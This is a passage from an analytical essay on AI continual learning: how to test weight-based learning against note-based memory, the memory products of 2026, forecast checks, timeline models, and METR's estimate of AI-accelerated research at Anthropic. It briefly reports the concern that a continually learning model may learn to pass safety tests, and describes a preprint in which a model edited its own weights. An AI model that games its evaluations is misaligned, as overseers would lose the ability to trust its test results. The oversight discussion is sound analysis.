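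Suppose the clerk still scores 68% without its notes, an apparent sign of learning in the model, but scores 41% on invoices from new suppliers, where a fresh copy scores 40%. Training has then stored facts about particular suppliers in the weights, where they work much like a list in a file.

Suppose the clerk fell to 42% without its notes but scored 63% on the new suppliers with them. The notes must then contain methods as well as facts, such as checking the delivery record before querying the price. An employer would rather have the method than the memorised suppliers, and so would anyone looking for evidence that Patel's bet is closer to coming true, although only the memorised suppliers could count under Knoche's question.

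The firm has to test the fresh copy on the new suppliers too, since their invoices may be easier. It should also check whether experience has made the clerk worse at some invoices. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites research in which raw records of earlier work made agents worse at new tasks, while general lessons drawn from experience did not. An average score can hide such harm if the clerk improves on most suppliers and gets much worse on a few.

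### Cost per job and old abilities

If the amount of text a model reads before each job rises steadily with experience, that is a sign it relies on notes. If the clerk adds 200 tokens of notes after every job and reads all of them before the next, it reads 20,000 tokens before its 101st job. If the same lessons were in its weights, it would read none. *SKILL0* (2026), which trains agents with skill files and then removes them, reports fewer than 500 tokens of context per step afterwards.

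A flat bill is much weaker evidence of learning in the weights. Software that retrieves only the ten most relevant notes keeps the reading cost roughly constant however many notes there are. Total cost can even fall, because a clerk with notes on where to look makes fewer searches. The firm would have to count the tokens of stored material separately from other tokens.

Changes to the weights may also affect performance on unrelated tasks. The firm could test the clerk on letter-writing and tax arithmetic before it starts and again after 100 jobs, with its notes turned off both times. A clear decline would suggest catastrophic forgetting in the weights. *ForgetBench* (2026) points out that when a system with external memory forgets, by contrast, it has failed to find or manage what it stored. If scores don't decline, that proves little, since rehearsal can prevent most of the forgetting.

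The new lessons also need a later retest. Suppose the clerk does 200 other jobs and then returns to disputed invoices. It now gets 64%, while a fresh copy still gets 40%, so it has kept 24 of the 30 points it gained, or 80%. Dividing by the original gain helps distinguish a clerk that forgot from one that never learned much. *RPMem* (2026), which stores lessons from successive sessions in a parametric memory of fixed size, reports 86.7% accuracy just after the relevant session and 86.5% after later ones. That is very good retention, though answering questions about past sessions is easier than settling an invoice.

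For skills that are more like habits than facts, *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) proposes another retest, which clears the working context and checks whether a long-standing goal still shapes what the agent does. Stored notes remain available, so this test works best alongside the one that removes them. The paper predicts that lookup will work better for recent facts and that weight changes will help mainly with lasting goals.

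### A human in the same job

Patel's bet has to be judged against a person's learning curve. The firm could give a new employee the same invoices, file access and corrections as the clerk. Suppose she starts at 30% and reaches 75% after 100 jobs, while the clerk goes from 40% to 70%. If both improve at a steady rate, she overtakes it after about 67 jobs. A trial that stopped at 50 jobs would show the clerk ahead, 55% to 52.5%.

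Real trials may need to be much longer. Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to many employers, a new hire isn't worth more than she costs for at least six months. The firm would also need several people, because one unusually quick recruit could make any AI look slow. It should count corrections rather than attempts, since the clerk could practise on thousands of simulated invoices overnight.

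This comparison doesn't help to tell whether the learning is in the model or in its memory tools, because people keep notebooks too. A fair trial of Patel's bet would let both the employee and the clerk take notes.

### What outsiders could look for

Few outsiders can restore a commercial model's earlier weights, but they can watch how companies sell, document and test their products.

The most direct sign would be separate weights for each customer that update automatically from ordinary work. Stephanie Chan, in her slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. A supplier offering this would probably charge for storing the weights and provide a way to undo a bad update. Customers can already pay for a one-off fine-tuning run, but Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude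 this because someone has to start it.

Contracts are more useful for ruling out learning in the model than for confirming it. If the terms forbid all training on a customer's data, the product can't be learning about that customer's business by updating its weights. If the terms permit training, the supplier may want that permission only to improve its next general release. The terms would be evidence of learning only if they described training a model for that customer alone and specified what happens to its weights when the contract ends.

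Safety reports would have to change as well. For a model that keeps learning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logs of what it learned after release and a limit on how far it may drift from the tested version, with automatic retesting if it exceeds that limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues would also test how the model might change, by running copies through long simulated series of sessions and pausing their learning at intervals to examine them. A developer that published such limits and results would presumably expect its model to change. The absence of such reports would prove little, because a careless developer might sell a learning model without publishing any.

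Evaluators already test models again after release, but usually in response to separate events that someone can announce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, lists occasions for new tests that include significant model updates, fine-tuning for a specialised field, longer context windows and new tools. If evaluators began testing on a fixed schedule, or whenever a model had drifted by a set amount, that would suggest they were dealing with models that never stop changing. Chan points out in the slides that a model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn to pass these tests.

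The most persuasive commercial sign would be a firm keeping an old AI worker over a better new model because the new model lacks its experience. If that experience were all in notes, the firm could give them to the new model and switch. A firm might also keep the old worker because of a long contract or the cost of checking a new system, so it should first try the new model with the old notes.

### AISI's indicator

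Forecasters who want an outside body to track the question can look to AISI. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most mental work, including one on continual learning after deployment. They drew on interviews, a literature review and a workshop. As of September 2025, they judged that AI systems were not adaptable enough.

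AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary published that October, says that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for learning continually on their own. Some of the experts interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. As a leading indicator, AISI proposes to watch techniques, such as SEAL, that let models adapt their own weights in response to new knowledge or examples. It would take progress more seriously if these techniques moved from laboratory demonstrations to real applications.

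That indicator is sensible, but like Knoche's question it sets no threshold for how much a model has to learn. AISI also accepts that better use of context windows could make AI more adaptable at work, so AI clerks could improve a great deal without meeting its indicator. Most of the experts AISI consulted believed that scaling up language models would be enough to produce AGI, and AISI warns that these experts don't represent the full range of opinion.

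### When the distinction doesn't matter

An employer might reasonably ignore the distinction between learning in the model and better memory tools. If the clerk settles 70% of disputed invoices, can still do so after three months on other work, and handles new suppliers, the firm has what it wanted. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that continual learning doesn't strictly require weight updates, and that memory should be judged by whether it improves later actions. By that standard, the transfer test and the delayed retest matter more than the test that removes the notes.

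Notes also have advantages over changes to the weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most agents in use rely on stores that people can read, because knowledge in the weights is hard to inspect, delete and update. A finance manager who finds a wrong rule in the clerk's notes can cross it out. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which external memory did better than updates to the weights. For a job made up mostly of facts and procedures, the employer seems right to care about the results and not about whether the weights changed.

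The argument is less convincing for tacit skill, because it assumes that notes produce the same competence, which Patel denies in the case of the saxophone. A firm could test this by giving a fresh copy the complete notes of an experienced AI video editor. If the copy edited jokes badly while the experienced one edited them well without notes, the skill would be in the weights, and the employer would have good reason to care where the skill is stored.

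The distinction can also matter financially. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the clerk's 20,000 tokens of notes cost six cents per job. If moving those lessons into the weights cost $50, the firm would need about 833 jobs to recover the money, without counting the expense of running separate weights. That wouldn't be worthwhile for a small builder, but a company with a million disputed invoices a year would save up to $60,000 annually.

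Whether a system learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes also affects how far anyone can rely on tests done before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that even a system with frozen weights and a growing store of notes behaves differently from the one that evaluators tested, and that two customers' copies can come to behave differently from each other. But an investigator can read the notes, remove a harmful one, or switch them all off and get back the model that passed.

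Problems in a model's weights can't be fixed so simply. An update may also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after training that rewarded a "nerdy" personality. Restoring an earlier version would undo the harm, but it would also erase everything useful the model had learned since. In Chan's scenario, 500 companies whose models changed every minute would produce 720,000 new versions a day, far more than anyone could test in full.

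## Have the predictions for 2026 been met?

Three predictions about continual learning can be checked around the end of 2026. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution within the year. Patel expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning, which would count as progress but leave human-level learning years away. Mowshowitz expected skill files and context to be more than good enough, and thought this would soon be clear.

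### What the companies released

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a feature named dreaming, which reviews past sessions between conversations and rewrites the stored notes. This is simpler than what Patel meant by the word, which was practice in a simulated workplace.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that turns a user's chats into a written profile, which ChatGPT consults in later conversations. The process also updates the profile, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives OpenAI's own scores, in which ChatGPT's success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. It still fails about one time in six, so the feature is some way short of the "infinite, perfect memory" Altman had talked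 of.

Anthropic added memory to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on long tasks. The agents save what they learn as files, which several agents can share and developers can export, delete or restore to an earlier version, according to Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents*. Dreaming followed in May 2026 as a research preview. It reads the existing files and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of files without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the old set unchanged, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published in November, reports the company's experiments with these tools. The post's definition of agent memory excludes changes to the weights, as noted in 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the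 post.

It is harder to tell how the newest always-on agents learn. In September, OpenAI unveiled Dots, agents that each have a cloud computer and keep working after the user leaves. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they carry context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. That sounds like memory scaffolding, though it doesn't rule out training as well. Meta's Muse agent can book tickets and track expenses from a watch, but *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (ETV Bharat, 2026) doesn't cover how it remembers anything. OpenAI also launched Presence, a product for companies whose agents have to adapt as policies and customers change. OpenAI (2026) says this takes "systems, evaluations, and deployment expertise", which could mean new instructions, new training or both.

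| Product | Do the weights change through use? | When it updates | For one customer or all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Not as OpenAI describes it | In the background | One user |
| Claude Managed Agents memory | No | During sessions, and when a developer runs dreaming | One developer, whose agents can share it |
| Claude Code automatic memory | No | As it saves notes | One user or project |
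| Google's Personal Intelligence | Not as Hassabis described it in January | Unclear | One user |
| OpenAI's Dots | Unclear | Unclear | Context follows one user |
| OpenAI's Presence | Unclear | Unclear | One company |
| Meta's Muse agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cursor's edit suggestions | Yes | Continually | All users |
| Trajectory's retraining service | Yes | Automatically, at an unstated interval | One client |

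Products whose weights change through use therefore exist, but neither Cursor's nor Trajectory's shows that a leading general model learns a particular customer's job in its weights.

Developers often replace the leading models with new versions, and each release gives every customer the same new weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A few weeks earlier, Meta had released Muse Wonder and Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*.

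Researchers went further in experiments. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that was given those weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit to itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions in that set-up, and smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session also started again from the original weights, so this would not satisfy Knoche's Manifold question, which requires that learning accumulates.

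### How good have written notes become?

Anthropic tested its models on the database questions from Continual Learning Bench, starting every question in a new session with access to a lasting folder of notes. Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with the notes and 0.655 without them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. If the maximum is 1, the gain by the benchmark's formula is:

(0.838 − 0.655) ÷ (1 − 0.655) ≈ 53%

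Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6% on the same task in the benchmark's original tests. The set-ups differ and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the comparison is rough, but the quality of the notes clearly improved. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses and often didn't read them. Opus 5 was the first model that usually wrote down rules with the reasons to believe them. With notes, Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 from a slightly higher starting point, so the benefit of notes did not grow between the two versions.

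In the game *Pokémon Red*, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in about 10,000 steps and won one badge. Fable 5 kept ten files and won four. Fable 5 is far more capable in general, so the difference can't all be due to its tidier notes. A more useful comparison keeps the model the same. Claude had written down the wrong location for a landmark, kept falling off the same ledge, and never reached the next city. When Anthropic ran dreaming on the folder, Claude checked the note against the session records and corrected it. Using the corrected note, it reached the city. This is a single case, but it addresses a real weakness, because a false note can mislead every later session.

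Dreaming was less impressive as a way to learn a company's business. Claude spent 128 sessions building a set of linked pages about some 350,000 internal files from a software firm. With those pages alone, it met 48% of the marking criteria on 25 questions, while a model that searched the files met 53%. Using both raised the score to 61%. An employee who had spent months with those files would presumably do better than a newcomer who could search them, so there is still much room for improvement.

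### Three verdicts

Douglas's prediction has until 31 December to come true. "Solved in a satisfying way" is not a specific test, but on an ordinary reading he looks wrong. According to IT之家, Anthropic still described deciding what to write, keeping notes current and stopping errors from building up as challenges in a November post. It would probably have described them differently if it had solved the problem to its own satisfaction.

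Patel was right in substance, since the companies released partial progress and nobody has shown a system that learns any office job as a person does. Whether he was right about the label "continual learning" depends on which companies count as laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic call the features above "memory" and "dreaming". Trajectory sells its work as continual learning, but it is a start-up that adapts other people's models. A June notice in Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) applies the same tag to a factory-vision feature from MVTec, but Patel was clearly writing about the companies that build general models. He also predicted that human-level learning may take another five to ten years. Unless the ability arrives early, that prediction can't be proved wrong until the 2030s.

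Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would be the main method and that they would be plenty good enough. The first claim has held up well. The second sets no standard for "good enough", and the results are mixed even on a generous reading. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle in a test named Continual-ARC. However, it picked only six memory entries before it saw each task, and these included the right rule on just 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Better software could fix that. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study with a more awkward result. Once facts had changed, an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one without any memory scored 0.31, and letting the newest entry override older ones didn't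 help.

One piece of market evidence does favour him. He argued that any learning in the weights would have to start again with each new base model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, which puts a model's half-life in use at about six weeks. If use really halved every six weeks, after six months it would be at:

0.5^(26 ÷ 6) ≈ 5%

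of its earlier level. A firm that spent those six months teaching one model's weights would have an expert that most other customers had abandoned. Vercel's customers are software teams who can switch easily, though, and some of them still use older models heavily. They might also switch less if leaving meant losing an experienced worker.

The "plenty good enough" prediction has not yet been met, and the "clear" one certainly has not. "Within the year" might mean by the end of 2026 or within 12 months of his February forecast, which is at most a couple of months later.

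### Predictions still to fall due

| Prediction | Falls due | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert: AI's grasp of context starts to seem magical | February 2027 | Who has to find it magical |
| *AI 2027*: the leading model's weights update daily | Early 2027 | Whether outsiders could tell |
| Amodei: a "good chance" that Anthropic solves continual learning | February 2027 to February 2028 | Whether longer context counts |
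| Patel: weekly lessons may go into the weights | End of 2027 | He gave no probability |
| Manifold: a top-ten model with weight-based learning | Before 1 January 2028 | Whether an update the user approves is automatic |

*AI 2027* predicts that a developer will train one model almost continuously with reinforcement learning. This could happen without any customer noticing, since a company can update a model daily for internal use. Such training also differs from an AI clerk learning to handle one firm's invoices.

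Amodei's forecast could most easily be judged as met, since longer context might count towards it. Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, was released in November with a context window of one million tokens. An increase to the 10 million or 100 million that Amodei mentioned to Patel would be a noticeable advance, but Anthropic would still have to show that a model can use six months of experience at that length.

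### Does a good record on other forecasts carry over?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI progress, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only a little. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

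Many of the misses were large. Todd himself predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, has daily weight updates starting in January 2027. At the estimated pace, counting from publication, they would start between about March and October 2027.

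Multiplying Amodei's one to two years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from February 2027 to February 2032. Douglas's prediction for 2026 would stretch to the end of 2028. Sceptics and enthusiasts could both accept those dates, since Amodei's range ends in the year of Patel's even-odds bet. But Todd's rule comes from promises with shorter timelines about other abilities, so it is a rough correction at best.

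Maths is the best reason to think the record does carry over to continual learning. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having real new insight. The gap turned out smaller than he thought. People who now say continual learning needs a new idea could be making the same mistake.

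Still, maths had scores that rose for years and proofs that a computer could often check. Nobody has a comparable series of scores for learning on the job, and Continual Learning Bench has existed only since 2026. Todd blames many of his own misses on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and a forecaster can't make that mistake without a trend to doubt. The same doubt could have caused errors in forecasts of maths, coding and revenue, so the many misses provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

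Todd's scoring also leaves out claims too vague to score, including Douglas's. Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Patel would say that this is because the models can't learn their jobs, but slow adoption by firms would explain it equally well. The lack of an effect is still a reason not to predict when the AI video editor will arrive from a run of beaten benchmarks. Todd's results justify somewhat earlier dates for better memory tools, where scores already exist and are rising, and a smaller shift for human-like learning from a few corrections, where nobody yet has a score to extrapolate.

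## How do these predictions enter AI timeline models?

An AI timeline model calculates dates for milestones from assumptions about research, computing power and current abilities. One common milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's programming. Modellers can extrapolate scores on programming tasks, but they have no long series of scores for learning on the job, so they have to rely on argument to decide where it belongs in the model. Patel treats it as a requirement for most of what follows. Kokotajlo expects it to result from automated AI research, and Greenblatt thinks automated research can proceed without it.

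### Which comes first, learning or automated research?

Patel thinks AI can't take over most white-collar work until it can learn on the job. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do this by 2032, and that forecast largely determines when he expects everything that depends on it. Better coding models would not bring these dates forward much unless they helped to solve the learning problem.

In a June 2025 reply to Patel's essay, Kokotajlo said their only serious disagreement was about when AI will learn on the job as humans do. Patel gave even odds that an AI would be able to do someone's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought that was roughly as hard as superhuman coding, which he expected in early 2028. But he gave human-like learning a 50% chance by the end of 2028, while Patel's even-odds date was 2032. He argued that once AI does the coding, researchers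 will find better algorithms faster, which will lead to full automation of AI research and even faster progress. An advance that seems due in 2032 would then come later in 2028.

His learning forecast therefore depends on his coding forecast, so a later date for the automated coder would also mean a later date for learning. The coding forecast had already moved back. While writing *AI 2027*, he had expected the explosive phase of AI progress to come in 2027, but by publication his median was 2028. He explained that improvements to the timelines model had given later dates, that METR's data were consistent with a slower trend, and that AI agents were slightly worse than he had expected.

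Greenblatt thinks AI companies will probably automate their research fully before any AI matches the best people at learning from little experience. An AI can make up for low sample efficiency by practising in many artificial environments, spending a lot of computation on each scarce piece of feedback, and training on far more data than a person ever sees. He supports this ordering with an estimate that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon do 10²⁷ in one training run:

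10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If an AI learned as efficiently as the best people and used no more computation than a brain, that run would almost immediately produce something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concludes that AI will either stay less sample efficient than people for some time or need much more computation for each example. This is a good argument that fully human-like learning would be very powerful and so may arrive late. It is weaker for Patel's video editor, because an employer wouldn't mind if the AI used a thousand times as much computation as a brain to learn from each correction.

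Kokotajlo and Greenblatt agree that the automated coder comes before human-level learning. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers would then solve the learning problem. The disagreement is partly about what kind of job AI research is. Like the payroll programmer's work, much of it leaves a written record in code and experiment logs. One of the safety researchers surveyed in 2026 suggested that AI companies' internal systems may already share a lot through codebases and skill files. But experienced researchers also have a sense of which experiments are worth running, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. If it matters a great deal, automating research may require the same on-the-job learning that automated researchers are expected to develop.

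### The path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes continual learning as developing in stages rather than through a single breakthrough. In early 2026, the leading models can finish programming assignments that take hours but are still bad at long tasks in general. Weekly fine-tuning runs then become daily ones, and by early 2027 the leading model is training almost continuously. Kokotajlo called this stage "janky" and expected more elegant methods by the middle of that year. In the scenario, the developer finds a more efficient way to learn from the results of tasks its AI has spent a lot of effort on.

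The daily updates are much easier to achieve than the efficient method. Suppose a company retrains its model every day on 100,000 coding sessions. The model would keep getting better at code, but the five corrections that a video-channel owner makes each week would be five items among that week's 700,000. Updating more often doesn't help the model learn more from each correction. Daily updates could still be enough for the scenario, because an AI company has plenty of programming data and mainly needs a better programmer.

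*AI 2027* could therefore be right about daily updates and wrong about the video editor. The scenario depends on AI becoming good enough at research to find the efficient method, and most of the disagreement with Patel is about that step.

### What the AI Futures model includes

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) defines two of the model's milestones. The automated coder milestone is full automation of coding, and superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

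Both definitions concern what an AI can do rather than how it learns. An automated coder would count even if its weights never changed and it relied entirely on notes. A superintelligence could hardly count if human recruits still learned office jobs better than it did, so human-level learning must arrive no later than superintelligence. Under these definitions, human-level learning could come before the automated coder or between the two milestones. A forecaster who agreed with Patel could adjust such a model by delaying the automated coder, or by requiring the AI to complete longer tasks before it counts as one.

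The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous one did, in significant part because its makers expected AI research to speed up less before then. Such a delay would weaken Kokotajlo's 2025 argument about learning. An automated coder that arrived at the start of 2031 could bring forward an advance otherwise due at the start of 2032 by at most a year.

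The model's dates also depend heavily on how the time horizon grows. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. One setting, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that setting could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

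A simplified example shows why. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours (about a year of full-time work), and the next doubling takes four months. Getting there takes seven doublings:

- If every doubling takes four months, the total is 28 months.
- If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 21 months.
- If each takes 10% more time, the total is about 38 months.

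A small change in the trend moves the date by 17 months, and a larger change or a higher requirement would move it much further. The METR note describes the AI Futures model as too sensitive to such changes and presents an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33. The simpler model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Patel's bet is also for 2032 but concerns a different event. In Greenblatt's view, AI could do 99% of this research and development well before it learns jobs as a person does.

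### What a time horizon leaves out

In METR's time horizon tests, a model carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. Two models that were equally good on their first day would therefore get the same time horizon, even if only one of them improved with experience.

The human comparison also leaves out most on-the-job learning. The people who set the task lengths are skilled but usually new to the project. Suppose a newcomer needs five hours to fix a fault in a company's software, while a programmer who has maintained the code for two years needs one. A model that fixes half of such faults gets credit for a five-hour task, although each fix replaces only one hour of that programmer's work.

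To match the experienced programmer on a task that takes her five hours, the model would need a horizon of about 25 hours, measured by how long the newcomer takes. That is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 further doublings, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months. A constant factor of five would be easy to include in a timeline model, but the gap probably varies, since experience helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others.

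Long tasks do require some learning, however. Someone rebuilding an unfamiliar payroll system over a month may spend the first week finding out how it works. To finish the same project, a model would have to learn much of this too and remember it until the end. Rising time horizons are therefore some evidence that models are getting better at learning within a task, but much weaker evidence that doing one project will make a model better at the next.

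### How much could faster research bring the date forward?

Kokotajlo's argument becomes easier to assess with numbers. Suppose human-level learning would arrive at the start of 2032 if research continued at its ordinary pace, and an automated coder arrives in mid-2028. That leaves 3.5 years of ordinary research. If research then goes s times as fast, learning arrives at:

2028.5 + 3.5 ÷ s

A fivefold speed-up reduces the wait to 0.7 years, giving about March 2029. A twofold speed-up gives spring 2030, and with no speed-up the date stays at the start of 2032. To reach Kokotajlo's date of the end of 2028, research would have to go seven times as fast. But the coder in his forecast arrives a little earlier. If it came at the end of March 2028, 3.75 years of research would remain, and a fivefold speed-up would cut that to nine months, which gives the end of 2028.

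The formula assumes that AI can speed up every part of the work, but some of it may depend on watching systems learn in real jobs. Patel's criterion compares an AI video editor with a person after six months, so testing this in a real job would take six months. A company could get more data by running a thousand trials at once, but it would still have to wait for the results before using them to design the next version.

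Let w be the number of years of real experience that research can't hurry, included in the original 3.5. The date becomes:

2028.5 + (3.5 − w) ÷ s + w

The table compares no such delay with one six-month trial and with three trials in a row.

| Research speed-up | No trial | One trial (6 months) | Three trials (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 |
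| Twofold | Spring 2030 | Mid-2030 | Start of 2031 |
| Fivefold | March 2029 | August 2029 | May 2030 |
| Unlimited | Mid-2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |

With three trials, making research infinitely fast saves only one year more than doubling its speed. If an AI coder arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's date for continual learning would then be very hard to meet, while a date around 2030 remains plausible even if AI speeds up research enormously.

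How much waiting is necessary depends on the job and on how well software can simulate it. One reader who replied to Kokotajlo doubted that code and synthetic data would be enough for self-driving construction trucks, because useful real data are sparse. A respondent to the 2026 survey raised another possible constraint, which is that AI may have to be widely used before it can gain much from learning in use. Companies would then need time to sell and install the systems, and automated researchers can do little to speed up customers' purchasing.

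### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an 11-week project in which METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

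METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR based the estimate largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

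Faster progress could have had causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny adds that other causes probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

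Individual employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made 55% of a project go 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would take:

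0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of its former time, so the company would move only twice as fast.

METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

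Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The estimate surprised some people who follow the question closely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the estimate Todd cites had events overall running behind it. The AI Futures Project had lengthened its forecasts partly because it expected less help from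 AI before full automation, so METR's finding is a reason to shorten them again.

It is also evidence against the strongest version of Patel's view, in which AI could contribute little to research until it learned on the job. But it doesn't show that AI can do the research alone. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. People can remember earlier work for an assistant and tell it, for example, that an experiment it proposes has already failed. Full automation would remove that help, and METR found only signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

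### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock offering. The risk factors include the possibility that AI-assisted research will improve the company's models faster than the company can develop safety measures for them (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). In an amended filing in early November, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

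*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes that definition from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the speedup came from AI's work on AI research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

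Based on the public report, Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in the amended filing that it had not found that any of its current models had crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice such accelerations.

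A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold met. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that after METR's report Anthropic could not be confident that the threshold was unmet. Part of the difference may arise because METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model. A pace of exactly double also lies well within METR's range, so the published evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

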